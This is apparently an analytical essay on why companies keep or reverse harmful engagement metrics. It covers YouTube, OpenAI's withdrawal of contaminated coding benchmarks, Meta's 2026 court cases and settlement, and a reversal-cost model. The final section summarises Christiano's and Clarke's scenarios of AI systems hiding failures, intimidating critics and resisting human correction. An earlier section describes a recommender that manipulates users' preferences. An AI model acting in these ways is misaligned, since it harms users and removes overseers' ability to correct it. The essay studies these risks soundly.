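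Instagram's experience was less decisive. In 2019 it began hiding the number of likes on other people's posts from some users, to reduce the pressure to compete for them. It found that some people liked the change and others were annoyed, and in 2021 it let everyone choose but showed the counts by default. Sceptics can point out that Instagram let users decide a trade-off they disagreed about. But people who compare themselves with others most anxiously may be the least likely to hide the counts, and hiding them doesn't stop Instagram from using likes to rank posts.

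### YouTube's three changes

YouTube's first change of metric, from clicks to watch time, is close to what sceptics would predict. YouTube says it learned in 2011 that a click doesn't show that someone watched a video. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking about it in their bedrooms and be disappointed each time, but the system would count every click in those videos' favour. YouTube's announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compared relying on clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it. YouTube gave creators about a week's notice before it switched to watch time.

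Goodrow recalled the danger of leaving things as they were, telling Businessworld that the recommendation system was like a rocket booster that would quickly carry the product far in whatever direction the company pointed it. YouTube gave up about a fifth of its views roughly a year after it recognised the problem. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies can't give up a measured gain, though YouTube did expect to gain something else it could measure.

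The change in 2019 concerned borderline videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules without doing so, such as those that promote miracle cures or claim that the earth is flat. YouTube had known of the harm for at least a year before the change. According to Fortune (2019), its announcement appeared to answer a BuzzFeed article, which had found the site still recommending conspiracy videos and material from hate groups a year after it had promised to fix the problem.

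YouTube has human evaluators judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, among other things. It then trains a model to apply similar judgements to every video on the site and demotes those the model classifies as borderline. By December, YouTube (2019) had made over 30 changes of this kind. It reported that the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70 per cent.

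That figure leaves out viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. If half of all borderline viewing had come from the recommendations that YouTube counted, a 70 per cent fall in that half would have reduced the total by 35 per cent. Borderline videos also drew little viewing to begin with. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* puts them at a fraction of 1 per cent of what Americans watched on the site, less than meditation videos. This helps explain why YouTube could demote them without losing much viewing, and makes the case weaker evidence that it could as easily demote something popular.

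YouTube argues that it had no commercial reason to recommend these borderline videos. Its rules bar many of them from carrying adverts, and many advertisers avoid them, so an hour spent watching them may earn less than an hour spent watching something else. It also found that videos claiming the earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos that say it is round. But the average could be low even if a small group of people watch a great many of them, and critics worry most about that group.

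YouTube's best evidence on whether demoting videos reduces watch time comes from an earlier change, in 2015, when it noticed sensational tabloid material on people's homepages and began demoting it. Over two and a half months, watch time was 0.5 per cent higher with the limits than without them. If managers had kept the material because they feared losing watch time, they would have been wrong, as Facebook's managers were about its angry emoji. YouTube's account gives no equivalent figure for the 2019 demotion of conspiracy videos, and the tabloid result can't show how that change affected total watch time.

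### A test with no advertisers

OpenAI's two benchmark decisions help show how an organisation behaves when it has little to lose. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI models. Its 500 problems come from real faults and feature requests in open-source software. A model changes the program's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. The score is a proxy for how well the model can do a software engineer's job. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those with faulty tests or unclear instructions.

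The filtering missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned. A model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave the function another name.

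About 82 of the 500 problems had such faults. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a later version of the software. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore mean that a model remembered more of the answers.

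OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and, on 23 February 2026, urged other developers to stop too. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

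The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of these problems. If only about 70 per cent were sound, the model must have passed some broken problems, amounting to at least a tenth of the total. It could do so because some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. Other tests are too strict, so the score can be wrong in either direction.

Sceptics can fairly say that OpenAI dropped both benchmarks as soon as it had good evidence against them. SWE-bench Verified had been available for 18 months, but for most of that time OpenAI didn't know how bad the problems were. Companies also used high scores on it to advertise new models, so OpenAI's decision to drop it suggests that organisations don't keep every metric that makes them look good.

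But OpenAI had less to give up than this suggests. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the slowdown prompted the audit. Faulty tests were also making its models look worse. SWE-bench Pro is a better example in this respect, because OpenAI criticised it while it still showed rapid progress. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

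People who blame entrenchment would also have expected OpenAI to act quickly, because no advertiser pays for benchmark scores, and no user forms a habit around them or stays because of friends. OpenAI could stop reporting a score by leaving it out of its next announcement. If organisations drop metrics faster without these obstacles, the obstacles probably explain some of the difference. The comparison is rough because the harm was also unusual. A bad benchmark misleads OpenAI itself, which uses such tests in its safety decisions, whereas a bad ranking mostly harms other people.

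OpenAI's decision did not end the metric's use elsewhere, either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still has a page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels it "Flawed" but describes how Epoch runs the test on 484 of the problems. An organisation can decide alone to stop using a shared metric, but others may still use that metric to compare it with its peers.

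### Whether a replacement is a reversal

People who believe in entrenchment also reply that many supposed reversals exchange one measure of engagement for another. YouTube's announcement of its 2012 change supports them. In it, YouTube described time watched as "one of the best indicators of a viewer's engagement" and promised to make engagement the leading indicator for recommendations. YouTube had decided that clicks measured engagement badly and wanted a better measure.

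The later move to satisfaction goes further, because surveys collect people's opinions directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. Social Media Today reports that YouTube sends out millions of surveys every month, and that a YouTube employee acknowledged people may watch something for a long time without feeling good about it afterwards. According to Tubefilter (2021), when a user asked how the recommendation system judges watch time, Goodrow replied that satisfaction mattered most after "responsibility", the company's term for limiting harmful content.

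Yet YouTube added satisfaction to the older measures without removing them. YouTube's overview of its recommendations lists the share of people who click on a video and the average time they watch it, alongside likes and surveys. Search Engine Journal also reports that clicks and watch time remain important. Without knowing how much weight each measure gets, outsiders can't tell how often a video that people watch for a long time but later regret still ranks above one they are glad they saw.

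The continued use of old measures is not a problem if the harm has stopped. Clicks still contain useful information, because nobody can enjoy a video they never open, and a company would be foolish to discard it. Many videos with misleading thumbnails disappeared after 2012, even though watch time is also a measure of engagement.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the metric. The sceptics are largely right if it means a particular formula, such as the number of clicks, because companies often replace those. But if it means engagement in general, YouTube has been optimising some version of it since before 2012. The formula YouTube adopted that year stopped rewarding misleading thumbnails, but it rewarded keeping people watching, including children who stayed up until two in the morning.

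Other changes leave the metric in place and treat a symptom. YouTube added rules to limit recommendations of racy and violent videos in 2011, tabloid material in 2015, videos that showed children in risky situations in 2016 and borderline content in 2019. It may have needed these rules because the underlying ranking kept promoting new kinds of harmful video that held people's attention. The rules could also be ordinary maintenance of a site where people upload new kinds of bad video every year.

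Treating a symptom is sometimes the best available remedy. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the earth is flat. Even an accurate measure of that viewer's satisfaction would not lead the system to stop recommending such videos, so YouTube overrides the viewer's preference. Its evaluators' judgements then become a new proxy, for accuracy and harm, which can also be wrong.

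### What a longer horizon corrects

Google's and Facebook's long-running tests suggested that a company that looks months ahead will correct some harms out of self-interest. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that looking further ahead can remove one harm and make another profitable.

Suppose a recommender can change what its users want. It can show a user ordinary news, clickbait or material designed to build a habit. News earns 2 points of engagement on every visit (all figures here are invented). Clickbait earns 3 on the first visit but only 1 on each later visit, because the user stops trusting the site. The habit-building material earns 1 on each of the first three visits and 4 on every visit after that.

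| Visits the system considers | Clickbait | Ordinary news | Habit-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 31 |

A system that maximises engagement over only the next visit chooses clickbait. With a horizon of three visits it chooses news, and with five or more it chooses to build a habit, which by then produces the most engagement. A longer horizon removes clickbait because clickbait eventually lowers engagement. It doesn't remove habit-building, because that harms the user while engagement keeps rising.

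Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified setting where a user has one of two sets of preferences and a change from the first to the second is permanent. The system scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment. If changing the user's preferences gives a higher long-run average score than leaving them alone, a system with a long enough horizon will always change them.

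In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system leaves him alone for three steps, he rates each step at 10, for a total of 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he rates the first step at −100 but becomes a believer and rates the next two at 100 each, for a total of 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone would score higher, 20 to 0. A system that maximised Bob's surveyed satisfaction over three steps would convert him, although he objected at the start.

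This is a problem for sceptics who rely on companies' long-term interests, but it isn't evidence that any company has done this. YouTube tested longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. Their example in which the longer horizon then leads to addiction is hypothetical, and they say it is an open question whether real recommenders learn such harmful strategies. A company could also notice the habit-building and forbid it, as YouTube did with borderline videos.

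Shortening the horizon also has risks. A system that can't plan ahead can't deliberately spend three visits building a habit, but it goes back to promoting clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is certain to prevent every kind of harmful influence. Someone has to decide which changes in people's preferences are acceptable, and they can't work that out from engagement data.

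### The reversals nobody hears about

The record above probably makes reversal look easier than it is. Companies like to describe problems they have solved, and they have little reason to publish a money-losing attempt they abandoned. The eight reversals could be most of those attempted or a small fraction.

Such a record leaves out decisions like those in the Facebook documents. The public learned only through a leak and a lawsuit that Zuckerberg had declined to extend a fix for toxic content, and that the company had dropped its audit of compulsive features. Instagram's test with like counts, which had mixed results, is an exception because users could see it while it was running.

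Some successes are also missing from the public record. A company may replace a bad metric before anyone outside notices, and may not want to tell people what harm the old one did. If such cases are common, the sceptics are right more often than the record suggests. Counting announcements can't show whether more failures or more successes go unreported. It would help if companies registered their attempts to fix metrics in advance and published the results either way, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

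## Which obstacle matters most: a model and the evidence from forced changes

When a court or regulator forces a change, the company has much less choice about which reversals to attempt or announce, so the results can show what had been preventing the change. In 2026 American courts and state governments put this kind of pressure on Meta. A small model of a company's decision helps interpret the results.

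### A company that regrets its metric

Suppose that using a metric earns a company an extra *v* a year. Adopting the metric costs *A*, abandoning it later costs *R* (the reversal cost), and the company looks *T* years ahead. The harm costs the company itself *h* a year, for example through lawsuits or lost advertisers.

Over *T* years, a company that adopts the metric gains *T*(*v* − *h*) and pays *A*. Adopting it is worthwhile if:

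*h* < *v* − *A*/*T*

A company that already uses the metric can carry on, which brings in *T*(*v* − *h*), or stop, which costs *R*. Stopping is better only if:

*h* > *v* + *R*/*T*

Suppose *v* is 10, *A* is 2, *R* is 30 and *T* is 5. The company adopts the metric if it expects the harm to cost it less than 9.6 a year, but then stops using it only if the harm costs the company more than 16 a year.

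Suppose the company expected a cost of 5 but finds that the true cost is 12. Had it known, it would not have adopted the metric. But carrying on loses 2 a year, or 10 over five years, while stopping loses 30. A company that reasons correctly will therefore keep a metric it regrets adopting.

The reversal cost of 30 might consist of 12 for backlash from users who have adapted, 10 for income lost during the transition, and 8 for rebuilding the supply of content from creators. Removing some of these costs lowers the level of harm at which the company stops:

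| Cost removed | Reversal cost left | Company stops if harm exceeds | Result when harm is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 16.0 | Keeps the metric |
| User backlash | 18 | 13.6 | Keeps the metric |
| Income lost in transition | 20 | 14.0 | Keeps the metric |
| Rebuilding supply | 22 | 14.4 | Keeps the metric |
| User backlash and lost income | 8 | 11.6 | Drops the metric |

Backlash is the largest cost of dropping the metric, but removing it alone would not make the company stop. The company stops only when the remaining reversal cost is below 10, which is what it would lose by carrying on, and the other costs still total at least that much. A regulator who eliminated backlash, perhaps by requiring long notice periods, might see the metric stay and wrongly conclude that backlash had never mattered. There may be no single most important obstacle, because several moderate costs can together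 keep a metric in place when none of them could alone.

A longer horizon also helps. If the company looked more than 15 years ahead, an annual loss of 2 would add up to more than 30, and the company would stop even with every obstacle still in place.

In the model, a temporary order can also have a permanent effect. Suppose a court bans the metric for five years and the company pays the 30. When the ban ends, the company faces the adoption decision again, and since 12 is more than 9.6, it doesn't go back.

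### Harm that falls on other people

That result depends on the company bearing most of the harm. Suppose instead that the metric does 30 of harm a year, of which 27 falls on users, their families and other outsiders. The company bears only 3, so *v* is larger than *h*, and the company would adopt the metric with full knowledge of the harm and keep it even if the reversal cost were zero. If a court banned the metric for five years, the company would return to it as soon as the ban ended.

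A regulator can change this decision with penalties that the company expects to pay for as long as it keeps using the metric. To make this company stop, the penalties would have to exceed 13 a year, whereas 6.6 a year would have been enough to prevent it from adopting the metric. A fine for past conduct has no effect in the model, because the company owes it whether or not it stops. It matters only if managers take it as a sign that more fines will follow.

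The model also leaves out competitors and treats costs as fixed, although real costs grow as people adapt. It adds the parts of the reversal cost together, but in practice they overlap, because users who leave in anger are part of both the backlash and the lost income. It also assumes that managers know the figures. If they think stopping will cost 30 when it would really cost 5, the true threshold is 11, and they are keeping a metric they would gain by dropping.

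### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations concern different parts of the model, so they predict different results when someone forces a company to change:

| Explanation | Part of the model | Expected result of a forced change |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to a measured win | Managers overestimate *v* or *R* | The company loses less than its managers forecast |
| Revenue | *v* is high | Income from the affected users falls and stays down |
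| Users have adapted | Backlash raises *R* | Users protest and use falls, but both effects fade within months |
| Network effects | *h* is low, because harmed users stay | Few users leave unless their friends leave too |
| Creators have rebuilt | Supply raises *R* | The service has less good material at first, and recovers as producers adapt |
| Someone only has to decide | *R* is low | The company complies quickly, with small or temporary losses |

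Small losses would fit both managers' attachment to a measured win and the sceptics' view that someone only had to decide. Telling the two apart would require knowing what managers expected beforehand. If they had forecast a large loss, they were attached to a gain that was smaller than they thought. If they had forecast a small loss and still did nothing, the sceptics would be right that nobody had made the decision.

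The revenue explanation also predicts that a company that loses income by changing its product will change it only for the people the order covers.

### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in a case against Meta and YouTube, and the companies appealed. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion (The Korea Times, *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so it takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes. Damages also do not require a company to change its product. The verdict mattered mainly for what it suggested about other cases. More than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have brought public nuisance suits against social media companies, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026).

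Companies have avoided some of these trials by settling. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had all settled the first federal school district case by 21 May. The next case, brought by the school district in Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027.

New Mexico went further than Los Angeles by also asking for changes to the product. It sued Meta on 5 December 2023 (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the general public.

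On 6 August he ruled that they were. He compared Meta to a polluting factory and wrote that the harm to children does "not stay contained by its platforms", but reaches families, schools, hospitals and the police. Most of the harm he describes falls outside *h*. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to deal with the consequences, including $420 million for treatment, as KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports. Meta owes this sum however it ranks posts from now on, so in the model the payment alone gives it no reason to change.

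Biedscheid also ordered changes for five years, including a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18, warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and fewer notifications. But PBS points out that the changes would apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

The judge refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He repeatedly cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields companies from liability for what their users publish. The order therefore limits how long teenagers can use a system that still optimises for engagement. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, notes that the algorithms he left unchanged carry Meta's adverts.

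Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* reports that Meta threatened in April to withdraw its apps from the state. If the threat was serious, Meta thought the changes New Mexico wanted would cost more than its business there was worth. But a company can make such a threat to influence a judge or the public, so it is weak evidence of what the changes would really cost.

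Mediafax's *Amendă record. Meta, obligată să plătească statului New Mexico 25 de miliarde* reports that another New Mexico judge imposed a much larger penalty in October, in a separate case about privacy. Meta was ordered to pay $25 billion for misleading users about their control over their data. The case arose from the collection of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, so it isn't evidence about engagement metrics. But it shows how large penalties can become when a court counts violations individually. The jury had found over 43 million violations, so the penalty was less than $600 for each.

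The European Commission has issued preliminary findings on addictive design. Companies can respond before the Commission makes a decision, and they don't have to change anything until then. The findings therefore provide no evidence yet about what a change would cost.

### What Meta agreed to change

The broadest changes come from a settlement that Meta reached on 26 August, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, California. States had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion. Other reports give slightly different totals, such as Clausen and Fernandez (2026), *Meta agrees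 to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the main agreement after a hearing.

Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* sets out most of the terms, which apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

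| Part of the product | What Meta must do for under-18s |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Limit it to two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting direct messages |
| Night use | Block feeds, Stories, Explore and Reels from midnight to 6 a.m. by default |
| Notifications | Silence most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Long sessions | Interrupt them after 15 minutes, and show reminders after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use |
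| Like counts | Hide them by default |
| Autoplay | Let teenagers turn it off, and let parents keep it off |
| Feed | Offer a chronological alternative that parents can make the default |
| Personalised ranking and targeted adverts | Nothing beyond offering the alternative feed |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Within a year, Meta must also get better at telling children, teenagers and adults apart. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that infinite scroll remains.

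None of these terms requires Meta to change how it ranks adults' feeds, so it can go on optimising them for engagement. It can do the same for teenagers within their two hours, unless they or their parents choose the chronological feed.

Some of the changes are still substantial. Hiding like counts by default reverses Instagram's 2021 decision to show them. The daily limit also changes Meta's incentives for the heaviest users, because a more compelling feed can't keep teenagers on the apps once they have reached two hours. But Meta has as much reason as before to try to get a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day on the apps to spend 50.

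How much use Meta loses depends on how many teenagers exceed the limit. If seven out of ten teenagers spend 40 minutes a day on the apps and the other three spend three hours, the total is 820 minutes. A two-hour limit reduces this to 640, a fall of 22 per cent that comes entirely from the three heavy users. A one-hour limit would reduce it to 460, a fall of 44 per cent. Both reductions would be smaller if some parents lifted the limit or some teenagers passed as adults.

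The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that design which holds young people's attention "is the business model working as intended". The settlement terms are consistent with this, since Meta gave up minutes and notifications but kept personalised ranking and targeted advertising. However, Meta may have kept its ranking because the states had little power to take it away, rather than because it valued the ranking above everything else. Biedscheid had ruled three weeks earlier that he couldn't order changes to Meta's algorithm, so the states had reason to doubt that they could win such changes at trial.

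### Meta's conditions about its rivals

The settlement gives better evidence about what Meta feared from competitors. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept equivalent restrictions, the default daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, the night-time block gets longer, and Meta owes the states more money. The Korea Times reports that the conditional payment is about $5.3 billion, and that Meta owes it only if YouTube and TikTok together pay the same amount. WYSO describes this as an apparent attempt to limit the competitive harm to Meta if the other companies don't accept the restrictions.

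Bansal and Hendrix describe another clause about companies that don't yet compete with Meta. A new app could undo the condition of industry-wide adoption if at least 5 million teenagers used it for at least 30 minutes a day, four months in a row. Meta evidently thought that teenagers who reached their limit might switch to another app.

Platformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose that Meta and one rival each earn 10 from teenagers, and that each expects to lose 2 in lawsuits if it doesn't limit how much teenagers use its product. If neither sets limits, each keeps 8. If both set limits, they lose some advertising but avoid the lawsuits, and each keeps 9. If only one sets limits, some of its teenagers move to the other, so it keeps 7 and the other keeps 10. Whatever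 its rival does, each company earns 1 more by not setting limits, so both end up with 8 instead of 9.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues saw attention move in this way when they hid toxic posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, it isn't enough for one company to decide to stop. This weakens the sceptics' argument, which is about what a company's own managers could do. It also makes a law or a shared settlement more useful than putting the same pressure on each company separately.

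Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join, saying "we cannot do it alone". If they do, Meta will have to pay billions more and halve the daily limit for its teenage users. If the letter is sincere, Meta expects to gain more from its rivals' restrictions than it would lose from those terms. But the letter was also good publicity, and Meta may not expect them to accept. A law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) sees the settlement as a way to constrain TikTok and YouTube. On either reading, Meta cared about its position relative to its rivals, which fits the revenue explanation better than one based on habits or creators.

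### Why agreeing doesn't show that the changes are cheap

The payments are spread over ten years, so even the full $17.1 billion comes to $1.71 billion a year, or about 0.85 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The scholar in Fortune compares this to a 1 per cent tax. Meta's shares rose by 2.3 per cent after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Techopedia. Perhaps neither the money nor the restrictions cost Meta much.

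But the settlement also freed Meta from a much larger risk. Anadolu Agency reports that the four states in the trial had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties. If Meta thought it had even a 10 per cent chance of paying that much, its expected loss was nearly $20 billion, more than the whole settlement. The shares could have risen because investors were relieved about the penalties, even if they expected the new limits to be expensive. The share price reflects both effects, so it can't be used to measure the cost of the limits.

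In the model, the lawsuits raised *h*. Meta had resisted the states' claims since 2023, but it agreed to terms within days once the trial had begun and its executives were giving evidence. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal was "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". That seems right, but a large enough threat can overcome even a high reversal cost, so we can't tell from Meta's agreement whether its reversal cost was high or low.

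### Objections to the verdicts and the settlement

Some critics think the courts are blaming the wrong thing. Meta argued in New Mexico that young people also use other platforms and that the case left out other causes of their problems. In the states' federal case, it argued that social media addiction isn't a formally recognised psychiatric condition. If Meta's metric does little harm, there is much less persistent harm to explain, and the settlement forces Meta to give up something that most teenagers enjoy.

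The deactivation experiments give this objection some support, since their average effects on well-being were small. But an average effect can be small even when a minority is seriously harmed, and those studies did not follow children through years of use. The existence of other causes does not clear Meta either, since a factory that produces a tenth of a river's pollution is still responsible for that tenth. Other causes do affect how much Meta should pay, but neither a jury's total nor a negotiated sum is a good estimate of Meta's share.

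Other critics worry about speech. A court that tells a platform what to recommend influences what people read, and a state government could use that power against material it dislikes. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports the concern that the states won concessions from Meta that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. A company can agree to restrictions that the government couldn't order, and the users whose access to speech is at stake take no part in the negotiations.

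The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, objects that state attorneys general seem to gain the power to enforce Meta's restrictions on "age inappropriate content". Meta has had trouble restricting such content without also excluding information about sexuality, reproductive health care and abortion medication. EFF adds that Meta will have to collect and keep more information about teenagers, and that nothing in the settlement stops the attorneys general from seeking it for their own investigations.

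These objections are stronger against some terms than others. Silencing notifications at two in the morning doesn't depend on what they say, but deciding which posts are inappropriate for a 16-year-old depends on the posts' content. Changing a ranking objective falls somewhere between the two, because a rule against optimising for time spent wouldn't ban any opinion but would still change which posts people see. American courts may therefore continue to force changes to time limits and notifications while leaving the metric alone.

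### Which explanation the evidence favours so far

The forced changes so far most strongly support the revenue explanation, particularly the idea that a company fears losing income to its rivals. Meta agreed to change when the expected penalties became very large, limited the changes to teenagers, and made the strictest limits depend on its competitors. This evidence comes from how Meta bargained, and most of the changes are too recent to have produced published results on use or revenue.

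Some evidence also supports the sceptics. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta says that Meta will make the changes "within months". If so, no technical obstacle prevented Meta from making them years earlier. Kelly Stonelake, a critic of Meta who worked there for 15 years, agrees with the company that the industry needs a common standard, but asks "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

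There is almost no evidence for or against the other explanations. The settlement does not change the main ranking, so it can't show whether creators would be slow to adapt to a better one. Teenagers can keep their accounts and send messages at any hour, so nobody has to leave their friends. Australia's age limit tests network effects more directly, but weak enforcement makes its results hard to interpret. It is also too early to know whether teenagers will protest against the new limits, or for how long.

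### Measurements that would settle more

Researchers could measure habit by tracking how much people use the apps after their eighteenth birthdays, when the limits stop applying. Suppose someone would settle at 180 minutes a day without a limit but has spent a long time under the 120-minute limit. If past use has no effect, they should go straight to 180 minutes. If habits work as Allcott and colleagues estimated for social media in 2020, they should average about 151 minutes in the first three weeks after their birthday and 161 in the next three, then gradually approach 180. Researchers would have to exclude people whose parents had lifted the limit and those who had already told Meta they were adults.

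Florida provides another comparison because, Mediafax reports, only Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the settlements, and New Mexico has its own order. If teenagers' use and advertising income fell in the participating states but not in Florida, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of what the limits cost Meta. Total revenue would be a poor guide. If American teenagers brought in 2 per cent of Meta's revenue, for example, and their use fell by a fifth, revenue would fall by only 0.4 per cent, which other changes in the business could easily hide.

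Meta might also apply the limits in Florida voluntarily. That would remove the comparison, but it would suggest that the limits cost Meta little, or at least less than maintaining two versions of its apps.

Researchers could measure the effect of competition by comparing what Meta loses while it acts alone with what it loses if its rivals join. The stricter limit would make this harder, because Meta would have to cut daily use to an hour when its rivals joined. Researchers would also need to know where teenagers spend the time they no longer spend on Instagram, which they can't learn from Meta's own data. If most of that time goes to TikTok or YouTube now, and much less goes there once those services have limits too, competition was a large part of the obstacle.

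If the New Mexico order survives the appeal, its end after five years would test the model's main prediction. A company that had kept its old practices only because stopping was expensive would have no reason to return to them, since it would already have paid that cost. If Meta brought back unlimited use and night-time notifications for teenagers as soon as it could, the continuing income from these practices would better explain why it had kept them.

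Meta's internal forecasts would help most, because they would show whether managers had overestimated the losses. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, internal documents and raw data. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. The auditor may be able to compare Meta's expected and actual losses, but researchers and parents have to rely on whatever Meta or the states choose to publish.

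## Whether more capable AI makes such harms permanent

In 2026 American states could still make Meta change its products by threatening it with large enough penalties. Some AI researchers expect corrections like this to become harder, and eventually impossible, as AI systems take over more of the work of companies and governments.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano set out an influential version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. This is much less use to someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion more than it improves help.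 The rest of his argument builds on this:

| Step | Observed or predicted |
|---|---|
| Trial and error favours goals that people can measure quickly | Observed |
| Machine learning increases this advantage | Partly observed |
| Under strong optimisation, proxies diverge from what people want | Observed in some products |
| For a while, people notice and correct the proxy or restrict its use | Observed |
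| Corrections become too complex for people to work out, so they rely on AI that also optimises a proxy | Mostly predicted |
| AI systems pursuing simple goals oppose large-scale corrections | Predicted |

YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI provide examples of the observed steps. The effect of machine learning is less clear, because it also makes some vague goals, such as viewers' satisfaction on YouTube, easier to measure. If AI gets better at measuring harm as fast as it gets better at pursuing clicks, the gap Christiano describes does not have to widen.

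In one of his examples, police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, and eventually achieve this by hiding failures and intimidating anyone who complains. At first a government can choose a better measure. But if AI systems do most of the policing, people may need other AI systems to work out what the police systems did. Someone then has to train those other systems on a measurable sign of success, such as how satisfied ministers are with their reports.

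Companies already rely on AI for some checking, but people can still test the results, as engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

Christiano expects that AI systems will eventually oppose large-scale corrections. He also doubts that people would agree anything had gone wrong, since many would be getting richer, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do most of the world's work. People would have no alternative to them, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

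### From delay to permanence

A difficult or late correction can still succeed. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) argued that Christiano had not made clear why the harm would become permanent, and proposed five mechanisms. Any company or state that stops alone falls behind its competitors. People who profit from the systems lobby against new rules. The harm is hard to judge because the figures that AI systems optimise all look good. Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. The systems resist correction. Clarke thinks the first three mainly delay a correction, while the last two could make the harm permanent.

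How much AI systems would resist correction depends on what they can do. Clarke imagines a police AI whose task is to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system with longer-term goals might run such a campaign or cut funding for research into better measures.

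In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that dependence and resistance matter most. But he expected that, as long as people could still prevent the failure, AI systems would replace individual workers rather than whole institutions, and would communicate in ordinary language that people could follow. Another commenter replied that replacing even one worker can make decisions harder to understand. For example, an editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

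Clarke's evidence is historical. In New Zealand, for example, individual Māori tribes gained from selling land to the British for guns and tools, but by 1872 the Māori had lost much of their control over the country's future. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same mechanisms did not lead to lasting harm. For instance, governments phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer even though producers profited from them.

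### Institutions that no longer need people

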